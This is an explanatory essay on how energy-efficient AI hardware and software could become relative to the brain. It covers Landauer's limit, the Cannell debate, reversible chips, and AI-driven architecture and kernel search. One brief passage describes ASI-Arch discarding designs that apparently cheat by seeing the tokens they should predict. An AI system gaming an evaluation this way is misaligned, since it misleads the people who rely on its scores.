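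Their startup, Exstill, has designed a chip that would hold all the weights and run the same model on about 3 millijoules per token. The chip exists only as a detailed simulation, and they estimate that its advantage would roughly halve if the GPU ran better-tuned software. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a design that builds the weights into a chip's metal wiring, and reports 1,047 times the energy efficiency of an H100.

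Such chips have little room for weights. The Taalas chip measures 815 square millimetres and holds 8 billion parameters, so storing one parameter for each of 10^14 synapses would take 12,500 chips, or about 10 square metres of silicon.

The chips that save the most energy are also hard to change. The Taalas chip runs only one model and allows only small adjustments to it. The Exstill design would accept new weights, but only for one architecture. An AI that redesigned its architecture would have to wait for a new chip or return to less efficient hardware. These chips are therefore poorly suited to rapid, repeated redesign, though an AI could move to one after settling on a design.

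### Why wiring costs grow faster on flat chips

The Stanford engineer Kwabena Boahen argues that the shape of a chip matters as well as the distance to its memory. Boahen (2022), in *Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence*, calculates how much wire a network needs if wires fill most of the space and signals use energy in proportion to the distance they travel. Each neuron has one long wire that crosses the chip, plus one unit of wire for each connection:

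total wire = neurons × (length of one side of the chip + connections per neuron)

On a flat chip, 256 neurons with 80 connections each fill a square with sides of 320 units, because 256 × (320 + 80) = 102,400 = 320 × 320. In three dimensions, they fit in a cube with sides of about 30.5 units and need about 28,300 units of wire. The flat version uses 3.6 times as much energy.

The difference grows with the size of the network. The last column below shows how much the energy for one pass rises when the number of neurons, M, increases 100-fold.

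| Layout | Energy grows in proportion to | Increase for 100 times the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, one wire per neuron | M^2 | 10,000 times |
| Flat, neurons share wires | slightly more than M^1.75 | more than 3,000 times |
| Three-dimensional, the same share of neurons signals | M^1.5 | 1,000 times |
| Three-dimensional, a shrinking share signals | M | 100 times |

The last row is the brain-like case, in which a smaller share of neurons signals as the network grows, so that it doesn't overheat. In the third row, heat grows in proportion to M^1.5, but the surface that sheds it grows only in proportion to M. A network with 100 times as many neurons would overheat unless the share that signals fell to a tenth of what it was. With that reduction, energy use grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but only because most of them stay silent on any one pass.

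Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, apply the contrast to GPUs and say that a GPU's energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons. Boahen's derivation doesn't show this, because a GPU has no separate wire for each artificial neuron. It runs the whole network on the same circuits, and the energy per token depends mainly on how many parameters it reads and multiplies. In the simplest flat case, the number of connections also grows with the square of the number of neurons, so the energy per connection stays the same. But Boahen shows that a flat chip with far fewer connections per neuron still needs energy in proportion to M^2.

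The case for the brain also rests on a calculation, not on measurements of animals of different sizes. It assumes that heat leaves through the outer surface, but blood vessels cool the brain from within. Engineers could likewise run coolant through a stack of chips. Ma and Patterson suggest a simpler remedy for stacked chips, running the processors at low voltage and a low clock speed. That would make them more like a brain but sacrifice some speed.

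### Copies and extra hardware

Unlike a brain, a trained network is a file that can be copied quickly and exactly. A 2 TB model can cross a 400-gigabit-per-second network link in 40 seconds. People pass on what they know through speech, writing and demonstration. Sending 2 TB at the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister found for human tasks would take about 50,000 years.

Copies can also learn together. In a common form of training, each copy of a network processes different examples and calculates how its weights should change. The system then averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so each one learns from the others' examples. Two people can't combine their synapses this way, because no two brains have the same wiring. Exact copies would be especially useful to an AI that redesigned itself, since it could change one copy, compare it with the original and discard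 the change if it failed.

*AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) describes three ways to add hardware: improving a single computing unit with better or more closely connected chips, linking many units into a cluster, and connecting data centres in different places. These add computing power but don't reduce the energy per operation. If matching one brain takes 1,000 watts, as the estimates by Carlsmith and Sharma imply, a 100-megawatt site could match 100,000 brains while using as much power as five million brains.

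More chips don't necessarily make a single train of thought faster, either. A large model has to be spread across several chips, which exchange many small messages for each token. Ma and Patterson point out that the delay of each message then matters more than how much data the links can carry. Adiletta and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model running on four H100 chips used only 32 percent of the peak memory speed while generating text. This is partly because reading a slice of the weights may take only tens of microseconds, and starting each calculation and communicating can take about as long. Independent copies of the model avoid most of these delays, so extra hardware helps more when a problem divides into separate parts.

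Power and memory limit how much hardware anyone can add in 2026. Ma and Patterson list power, space and carbon emissions among the usual constraints on data centres. Memory speed has fallen behind processing speed. Between 2012 and 2022, NVIDIA's GPUs became 80 times as fast at 64-bit operations but only 17 times as fast at reading memory. The capacity of a single memory chip used to quadruple every three to six years, but the latest fourfold gain will take more than ten years.

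Memory has become scarce as well. The price per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory rose by about 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, according to Ma and Patterson, and unexpected demand sharply raised the prices of all types of memory and storage in 2026. If an AI found a way to do the same work with half the memory, its developers could run up to twice as many copies without buying more memory, as long as their machines had enough processing power.

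## How far physics allows a computer to surpass the brain

Scarce memory and long wires limit today's computers, but better designs may get around both. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information that no design can avoid. The brain uses several hundred thousand times this minimum, based on a mid-range estimate of its computing power. Cannell argues that ordinary computers can become only slightly more efficient than the brain, and a 2023 prize contest drew more than 100 technical comments on his reasoning.

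### The least heat that erasing a bit can release

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the link between erasing and heat in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1, each equally likely. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so the number of states it could be in falls from two to one. Physicists measure disorder as entropy, which here equals k × ln(number of possible states). In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The cell's entropy therefore falls by k × ln 2. Total entropy can't decrease, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much as the cell loses, which they do by absorbing heat. At temperature T, the least heat that is enough is:

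heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to:

(1.38 × 10^-23) × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

The limit applies however a computer stores its bits, as Cook (2026) notes in *All you need is Tofolli gates*. One joule is enough for slightly more than 3 × 10^20 erasures. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought allows about two more for intermediate steps, which gives:

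(3 × 10^20 erasures per joule) ÷ (10 erasures per operation) = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule

Today's chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, three million times fewer than the limit. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, which is 600,000 times below the limit and close to Yudkowsky's figure of half a million. Carlsmith's full range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, puts the gap between 60 million times at the low end and 6,000 times at the high end. A computer at the limit could do the work of the 10^15 FLOP/s brain on 33 millionths of a watt.

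The physicist David Wolpert also expects neurons to be very far from the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he points to the complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit along its fibre. He gives the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, as an example of biology doing much better.

Physicists have come close to the Landauer limit in the laboratory. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) reports the first measurement of the heat from erasing one bit, in an experiment that used a laser to hold a tiny bead in either of two positions. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026), Fridman, Keren and colleagues pushed a vortex, a minute whirlpool of current in a superconductor, back and forth between two spots in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. They calculated the energy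 used from changes in the vortex's magnetic field. Pushing the vortex back and forth is not the same as erasing a bit, so they simulated an erasure with a model that matched their measurements. The simulated erasure used about five times the Landauer limit at 150,000 operations per second.

That vortex would have made a poor memory, because it also jumped between its two spots unprompted about 7,000 times a second. Another pair of spots in the same film would have held a vortex practically forever, but moving it between them took much more energy. Cooling the device to 4.2 kelvin reduces the minimum heat released by erasing a bit to a seventieth of its room-temperature value, but even an ideal refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the saving. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, makes the same objection to the device's claimed million-fold advantage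 over today's chips.

### Cannell's case for a nearer limit

A computer has to protect its bits from random heat motion, which occasionally knocks a particle over the energy barrier between 0 and 1. The chance of this is roughly:

error rate = exp(−E ÷ kT)

Here E is the height of the barrier, usually given in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, about 56 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. A 0.1 eV barrier fails about 2 percent of the time, while a 1 eV barrier fails about twice in 10^17 tries.

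*Brain Efficiency* takes 1 eV as the energy of a fast and reliable bit, and assumes that a conventional computer turns all of it into heat. Cannell gives an error rate of 10^-25 at this energy, or about two errors a month on a GPU. The simple formula gives more than a hundred errors a second, so a GPU might need closer to 1.5 eV.

A computer that used 1 eV to erase each bit reliably, and erased 10 bits per operation, could still perform 6 × 10^17 operations per joule, 12,000 times as many as the brain. The need for reliability therefore doesn't by itself put the brain near the limit, and Cannell's conclusion rests mainly on his claims about multiplication and wires.

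He treats a synapse as an analog multiplier, which represents a number by a quantity of something, in this case charged particles, instead of by digits. A count of N particles varies randomly by about the square root of N. To distinguish the 256 levels of an 8-bit number, a synapse therefore needs around 256 × 256 particles, or 65,000, and Cannell's more exact formula gives about 100,000. At 0.1 eV each:

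100,000 × 0.1 eV = 10,000 eV, or 1.6 × 10^-15 joules per multiplication

Performing 10^14 to 10^15 multiplications a second would take the brain roughly 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell adds that about 100,000 ions cross the receiving neuron's membrane when a typical synapse transmits a signal.

The result depends heavily on the 8-bit figure, because each bit of precision removed cuts the number of particles to a quarter. Bartol and colleagues found 26 distinguishable synapse sizes. By the same rule, telling 26 levels apart takes only about 700 particles, less than a hundredth of Cannell's number. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argues that the most precise ones account for most of the energy.

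Cannell models a wire as a chain of segments, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that moving a bit across one segment takes up to 1 eV. This comes to about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, or 10 femtojoules at low voltage with elaborate error correction. Wires on real chips use similar amounts, which he regards as strong support for the model. If each of the brain's nerve fibres carries about 10 bits a second, the model puts their total power use at up to about 1 watt. The minimum power for multiplication and wiring together is then a tenth of what the brain uses, or somewhat less.

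Cannell concludes that the brain is "about as efficient as any conventional learning machine" can be when limited to 10 watts, a radius of about 10 centimetres (set by the need for cooling), and about 10 billion experiences to learn from. "Conventional" excludes quantum computers and reversible computers, which avoid erasing information. He estimates that the brain's energy efficiency is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a machine of its size, but only within "a few" orders of magnitude of the limit for a machine of any size, because a smaller machine would use less energy by having shorter wires. Even on his account, a much smaller conventional machine might use far less energy than a brain. He also expects better software and brain-like chips to eventually bring human-level AI down to about 10 watts.

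### The replies and Cannell's answers

Cannell's essay is hosted on the online forum LessWrong, where a pseudonymous writer, DaemonicSigil, replied with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). DaemonicSigil accuses Cannell of presenting engineering problems as laws of physics.

DaemonicSigil disputed the 1 eV figure, arguing that the energy protecting a bit doesn't have to become heat. Cannell had cited a paper by the engineer Michael Frank for this figure, but Frank also explains there that a computer can recover some of the energy when it erases the bit. Only k × T × ln 2 has to be lost, however reliable the bit is. Cannell replied that conventional computers do lose all the energy protecting the bit, and that Frank was describing hypothetical reversible machines.

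DaemonicSigil also saw no reason why multiplication must be analog. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so even erasing both of them completely would need only:

16 × 0.02 eV = 0.32 eV

That is a tiny fraction of the thousands of electronvolts in Cannell's estimate. Cannell called the comparison nonsense because it leaves out the energy needed for reliable bits and the wiring inside any real multiplier.

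DaemonicSigil argued that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell had already accepted that light can carry signals very efficiently over long distances, but he thinks it is impractical for most of the wiring inside a chip because its wavelength is about 1,000 times too long. He also dismissed superconducting wires as impractical, but DaemonicSigil disagreed because some superconductors work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which engineers can easily reach. Cannell's better answer is that wiring uses, he estimates, about 90 percent of the energy, so eliminating that use would bring a tenfold gain, not a million-fold one.

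A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post questioned the restriction to brain-sized machines. Halving a machine's width halves the length of its wires and therefore its power use, but leaves only a quarter of the surface to shed heat, so each square centimetre has to shed twice as much. The commenter calculated that the machine would stay equally cool, because the heat would also have half as far to travel. Cannell doubted this, since a given flow of coolant can carry away only a limited amount of heat. Neither tested their claim, but engineers can pump coolant much harder than a heart pumps blood, so the brain's size is a weak guide to how small a machine could be.

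Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", but said his argument needed nothing stronger. He was disputing a scenario he attributes to Yudkowsky, in which an AI rapidly improves itself on ordinary GPUs. He saw no sign that reversible computers would be practical in time to matter. Other commenters replied that an AI more capable than people might invent the missing technology, and that only one of the approaches it tried would need to work.

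### The 2023 prize contest

*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* offered to reward entries that moved the debate forward, whichever side they took. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Steven Byrnes won $150 each, and Cannell helped pay for the prizes.

Erdil pressed both sides to state exactly where they disagreed, and suggested testing Cannell's figure for wires on a long cable. If the figure were a physical minimum, no cable could beat it. Erdil doubted that one would, but a commenter called spxtr did the calculation for a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. With 1 watt of signal going in, the cable turns 0.906 watts into heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second:

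0.906 watts ÷ (1.6 × 10^11 bits per second) ÷ 100,000 millimetres = 5.7 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre

This is 0.057 femtojoules, about 175 times less than Cannell's low figure of 10. The cable is far too thick for a chip, so the result doesn't show how to build better chip wiring. It does show that the losses in today's chips come from engineering constraints, not from a general law about wires.

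Byrnes, a physicist, explained that the model is wrong because the voltage in a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises almost simultaneously along its whole length. The model treats the wire as a chain of tiny segments, each losing energy as it copies the bit from the last, but no such series of copies takes place. The energy loss depends on the wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance, not on the wavelength of its electrons.

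Byrnes attributed the losses to voltage. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to the square of the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal could travel along the wire at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both, so charging the wires takes about 500,000 times as much energy as necessary. To avoid this, engineers would need billions of microscopic voltage converters or a new type of switch. Byrnes thought several such devices were sound in principle but did not expect them in commercial chips soon.

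DaemonicSigil won for *time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023), which describes a simulation of a particle that can occupy any of four states in a row. The outer two represent 0 and 1, and the middle two start at high energy, forming a barrier that protects the bit. To erase the bit, the simulated device gradually changes the energy levels until the particle moves into the middle, then pushes it into a single state. This used about 0.81 kT, compared with the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT, and failed once in 10^15 tries. A standard method that lifts the particle over the barrier used about 20 kT. The low-energy method is slow, taking about 1,200 times as long as the shortest typical time for a particle to jump between states, but a computer could make up for this by erasing many bits in parallel.

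Cannell objected that raising and lowering the barrier must use about as much energy as the method saves. DaemonicSigil answered that the barrier moves the same way every time, so its movement creates no new information to erase. Frank partly supported both. He confirmed that slower and more complicated methods can in theory come closer to the limit than conventional erasure, but added that most studies of these methods leave out the energy needed to control the device, which can be substantial.

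The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became much more sceptical of them and concluded that his model of wires was probably invalid. That seems right, and it removes the main reason for thinking that physics puts the brain near the limit. Cannell's figure of 1 eV still describes reliable bits in ordinary chips fairly well, and none of his critics had a working chip that avoids this energy use. Physics allows computers far more efficient than the brain, but that doesn't show how much of the possible improvement engineers can achieve.

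### The ceiling for conventional chips

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a technology in which transistors switch wires between two voltages. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient it can become. This is the work behind the 200-fold gain that Forethought cites, and one of its three authors is the Erdil who won the prize. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

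energy per operation = (energy per switch × transistors switched) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They estimated the best achievable values for a 4-bit operation:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.2 to 6 eV |
| Transistors switched per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 20 to 200 picofarads |
| Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
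| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

They then drew values from these ranges at random many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100 after adjusting for the H100's longer number format. This estimate could be off by about a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could plausibly range from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

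The middle of their range for one switch is about 1 eV, the same as Cannell's figure. He estimated that the GPUs of 2021 were 10 to 100 times short of their practical limit, so the two estimates overlap. They differ more on multiplication. An 8-bit multiplication needs about four times as many switches as a 4-bit one. At 1 eV per switch, it would use between 120 and 12,000 eV, not counting the wires. Cannell's 10,000 eV for analog multiplication is near the top of this range, so a digital circuit with few switches might need much less energy than he estimates.

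The table converts the various limits to 8-bit operations and compares them with a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts.

| Basis of the figure | Operations per joule | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Today's chips | 10^13 | one fifth |
| The brain | 5 × 10^13 | equal |
| Analog multiplication at 10,000 eV | 6 × 10^14 | 12 times |
| Ceiling for conventional chips (Ho and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10^15 | 24 times |
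| 1 eV per erased bit | 6 × 10^17 | 12,000 times |
| Landauer limit | 3 × 10^19 | 600,000 times |

Conventional chips could therefore become moderately more efficient than the brain, but this depends on how much the brain computes. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, it is four times as efficient as the limit for conventional chips. If it performs 10^13 FLOP/s, today's chips are 20 times as efficient as the brain.

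The ceiling also underestimates the energy needed for memory, because Ho and colleagues mainly counted the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Fetching one 8-bit weight from the H200's memory takes about 55 picojoules, enough for 65,000 operations at the ceiling's efficiency. A chip near the ceiling would have to reuse each fetched weight many thousands of times or store it beside the circuit that uses it.

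Progress towards the ceiling is steady but not fast. At 40 percent a year, the rate that Epoch AI reports, a 200-fold gain takes about 16 years. In June 2026 IBM announced a chip technology up to 70 percent more energy efficient than the one it presented in 2021 (Lee, 2026, *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*). A 200-fold gain would take ten improvements of that size. An AI that designed chips faster than people do could reach the ceiling sooner, but it would need a different technology to get past it. Ho and colleagues left out analog chips, optical connections, computing inside memory and reversible computing.

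### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything would have no minimum energy per operation. In 1973, Charles Bennett began studying how to design such computations, according to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*.

Ordinary circuits routinely lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A reversible circuit can instead use a Toffoli gate, which has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third if those two are both 1. If the third input starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original values.

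The drawback of computing without erasing is that every intermediate result stays in memory. To clear these results without erasing them, the computer copies the final answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which roughly doubles the number of steps. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for designing circuits that work this way, lists the drawbacks as additional signal lines, unwanted outputs and the work of undoing calculations.

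Reversible logic also needs a power supply that recovers energy. In an ordinary chip, the voltage changes abruptly, and the energy stored in the wires becomes heat. In adiabatic circuits, the voltage rises and falls gradually, so less energy is lost and the supply can recover some of the rest. Halving the speed roughly halves the energy lost per operation. Since the chip also performs half as many operations per second, it uses about a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that two such chips would match the original chip's speed using half the power.

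The savings on electricity therefore have to cover the cost of more hardware. If energy per operation fell exactly in proportion to speed, cutting it to a hundredth would take a hundred times as many chips, each running at a hundredth of the speed. Each chip would probably also have to be larger, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), which describes how to convert existing CMOS designs. Transistors also leak a little current all the time, so beyond some point slowing a chip further wastes more energy than it saves. RENESIS recommends the method for highly repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, and the matrix multiplications in AI fit that description well.

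In 2023 Cannell described the field of reversible computing as roughly one researcher, Michael Frank, and some students. Vaire hired Frank the following year. In May 2025 the company reported energy savings of 50 percent in initial tests (Kahn, 2025, *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show*). In an August 2025 test, Vaire's Ice River chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recovering power supply on the chip itself.

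A 30 percent saving is about what ordinary chips gain in a year, so the test matters mainly as a demonstration that the method works. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead. The engineer Aatmesh Shrivastava expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* called Vaire's component promising and said that further demonstrations must follow. Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years.

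Thermodynamic computers avoid spending energy on making bits reliable. They use random heat motion as part of the calculation, which suits AI programs that look for a likely answer instead of an exact one. Researchers at the company Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology think this could make some AI computations up to 10,000 times more efficient, but IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that they have only run simulations.

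An AI that matched the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw about 1,000 watts at today's realistic efficiency. Reversible circuits could cut this to 12 watts if they ran slowly enough, but keeping the same total computing rate would then take about 83 times as much hardware, even if the energy recovery worked perfectly and the reversible logic added no extra steps.

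## AI systems that redesign neural networks

Programs were designing neural networks well before language models could write working code. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google, popularized this kind of research. In neural architecture search, people specify the possible parts of a network and the rules for connecting them, and a program looks for the best combination.

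Zoph and Le's program was a small neural network that chose the features of an image-recognition network, such as the size of the filters in each layer. The system then trained that network, tested it on new pictures, and used the score to make successful choices more likely next time. It tried 12,800 networks over 28 days on 800 GPUs, and the best one got 3.65 percent of pictures wrong on a standard test. Its error rate was 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the best similar network designed by people, and it ran 5 percent faster.

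Later searches saved much more computation. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power uses a network from the EfficientNet family, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le published in 2019. They started with a search that rewarded accuracy and penalised computation, then enlarged the network it found using their own formula. Their largest network was as accurate as the best existing one, but had 8.4 times fewer parameters and ran 6.1 times faster. In *Primer* (2021), David So and colleagues searched for a better Transformer, the attention-based network behind most language models. At 1.9 billion parameters, their version needed a third of the training computation to perform as well as the original.

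Much of the credit for these designs belongs to the people who wrote the menus of options that the search programs choose from. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar (2019) found that picking designs at random from a good menu worked about as well as one of the leading search methods. David So and colleagues gave their program more freedom by using a menu of basic mathematical operations instead of ready-made layers, but no such program can use an operation that its menu leaves out.

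### How ASI-Arch works

Language models can write a new layer as ordinary program code, so the search no longer needs a menu of options. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that does this without human help once it starts. It looks for better forms of linear attention, which gives a model a memory of fixed size. It starts from DeltaNet, a human design that corrects what its memory holds before adding anything new.

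In each round, a language model modifies one of the ten best designs so far. It also sees four other designs from the top 50 and three notes on techniques that might fix weaknesses found in earlier tests. The notes come from a collection of about 150 that the team drew from some 100 research papers. The model writes the idea and the code together, because code written separately tends to differ from the idea. Other models then reject proposals that are too similar to earlier ones or contain errors.

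ASI-Arch next trains a small version of the network, with 20 million parameters, on a billion tokens. If the program crashes, a debugging agent reads the error message and corrects the code. A monitor stops any run that trains at less than half DeltaNet's speed. The system also discards any network whose prediction error is more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, because such a network has probably found a way to see the tokens it is supposed to predict. Surviving designs receive a score:

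fitness = (gain in prediction + gain on tests + rating by a language model) ÷ 3

The system compresses the first two terms so that one very large gain can't dominate the total. The rating covers originality, elegance, complexity and computational efficiency, but the formula contains no measurement of speed or energy. Finally, another model compares the design with its closest relatives, tries to identify which change made the difference, and stores its conclusion for later rounds.

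ASI-Arch ran 1,773 of these experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet at 20 million parameters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the baseline. They then retrained five at 1.3 billion. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU running for more than two years. If each GPU drew 700 watts, the GPUs used 14 MWh, less than the 22 MWh that a human body uses in 25 years.

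### Higher scores but slower networks

The best of the five designs scored 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet, averaged over 14 tests. Mamba2, a strong human-designed network with a different kind of fixed-size memory, scored 0.34 points higher. The table shows each network's gain over DeltaNet on the eight tests used during the search and on six new ones.

| Network | Gain over DeltaNet, all 14 tests | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests |
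|---|---|---|---|
| FusionGatedFIRNet (ASI-Arch) | +0.97 | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| HierGateNet (ASI-Arch) | +0.75 | +0.83 | +0.66 |
| ContentSharpRouter (ASI-Arch) | +0.57 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| PathGateFusionNet (ASI-Arch) | +0.44 | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet (ASI-Arch) | +0.07 | −0.02 | +0.19 |
| Mamba2 (human) | +0.34 | +0.71 | −0.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet (human) | −0.58 | −0.67 | −0.46 |

The five ASI-Arch designs gain 0.56 points on average, but only 0.29 on the new tests. Some of this gain could be luck, because a single test can move the overall average by almost half a point. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed refinement of DeltaNet, finished below the original mainly because it scored 6.6 points lower on one test of yes-or-no questions. Reporting the best of five designs also favours one that got lucky.

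Some of the new designs' improvement may also come from extra computation rather than better design. All the networks trained on the same 15 billion tokens, but the five finalists processed them more slowly, so their training would take 21 to 48 percent longer than DeltaNet's on the same hardware.

Xu and colleagues measured speed and memory but not energy. The finalists read text at 52 to 59 percent of DeltaNet's speed and needed 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. Xu and colleagues call this competitive because Mamba2 is about equally slow. If the chip drew the same power for every model, the finalists would use 1.7 to 1.9 times as much energy as DeltaNet to read the same text. An AI trying to save energy would therefore have done better to keep the DeltaNet it started from, unless it needed the slightly higher scores.

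The search appears to be repeatable. Xu and colleagues reran it twice with a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for 120 results each. The best designs scored 2.52 and 2.43 on the system's own scale. With the same model and 120 attempts, ASI-Arch produced a usable design 37 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose system that evolves programs. The same team did these reruns on small networks, so the results don't show whether the gains at 1.3 billion parameters are real. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies a similar method to the same task and reports nearly the same result, a best design with almost three times Mamba2's gain. It also uses the method to prepare training data and design training algorithms.

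Some of the lessons also worked in other networks, which is a better sign. ASI-Arch summarised what its 105 best designs had in common and used the summary to modify three other families of networks at 340 million parameters. The average score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA is the most similar to DeltaNet, and people had already refined the other two more thoroughly.

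### A stricter search in 2026

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 search that gives a fairer test of whether AI can find a more efficient design. Every network received the same total training computation, so a design that used more operations per token had to learn from fewer tokens. The search also rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline. With DeltaNet as the baseline, all five ASI-Arch finalists would have failed that check.

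The team consisted of 16 agents that all used the same language model, GPT-6 Astra. Each had a profile from a different field, such as dynamical systems or the design of algorithms for streams of data, to stop them from proposing the same kinds of ideas. They could afford only 80 rounds of research, so a formula decided which agent would go next:

priority = average reward + c × √(log(all rounds) ÷ rounds by this agent)

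An agent earns a reward when its design beats the best one so far, and recent results count for more. The second term gives less-tested agents a bonus, and c sets its size. An agent that has had one round gets a bonus about three times as large as one that has had ten. The chosen agent proposes a change, two reviewers check the mathematics and the novelty, and a separate agent writes the code. The proposing agent then studies the result and shares what it has learned.

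The search started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a linear attention design published earlier in 2026. The agents' best design, Context-First DeltaNet, keeps its table of keys and values and adds a list of numbers that contributes to the output regardless of the query. The agents found this design using models with 150 million parameters. When Liu and colleagues retrained it with 1.3 billion parameters, it outperformed Gated DeltaNet-2 in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and finding information in long texts.

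This result is better evidence of a software gain than ASI-Arch's, because the new network learned more from the same number of operations. It doesn't show an energy saving, since a design could still be up to 20 percent slower per step. Neither search rewarded low energy use, but the search behind EfficientNet penalised computation and found networks that needed much less of it. The choice of goal matters. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only language modelling, the improvements carried over less consistently to other tests.

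### AlphaEvolve and faster code for the same network

An AI can also make a network run more efficiently without changing its design. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has produced some of the best-documented gains of this kind. It keeps a population of programs and repeatedly improves them, a process that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection.

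A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and a program that scores solutions. A language model modifies some of the better programs. The system then compiles and scores the new versions and keeps the best of those that work. It can avoid accumulating near-copies of one program by letting several groups evolve separately, or by keeping the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes these techniques and applies the system to encryption software for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

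Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper reports four uses within the company's own computing:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle.
- A faster kernel for multiplying matrices cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. A kernel is a small program that carries out one type of operation on a chip.
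- Changes to the code for an attention kernel on GPUs made it up to 32.5 percent faster.
- A simplified arithmetic circuit removed unnecessary bits from a design for matrix multiplication, and Google planned to use it in a future TPU.

The kernel that shortened Gemini's training became 23 percent faster, but it had accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so the total fell by about 1 percent. Large gains in one component often produce much smaller gains overall. An AI would need 69 successive savings of 1 percent to halve its training time. A 0.7 percent saving across all of Google's data centres is still large in absolute terms, though it is a saving in computing capacity, not electricity.

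AlphaEvolve depends heavily on its evaluator and the people who write it. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery spent many months refining their goals, because they often didn't realize what they had failed to specify until they saw the results. Others can easily copy the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

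OpenAI has reported larger savings from a model that worked on its own software. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released that year, rewrote the kernels that run it, and that this work helped cut the total cost of serving the model by 20 percent. OpenAI also built a tool to check that the new code still calculated correctly.

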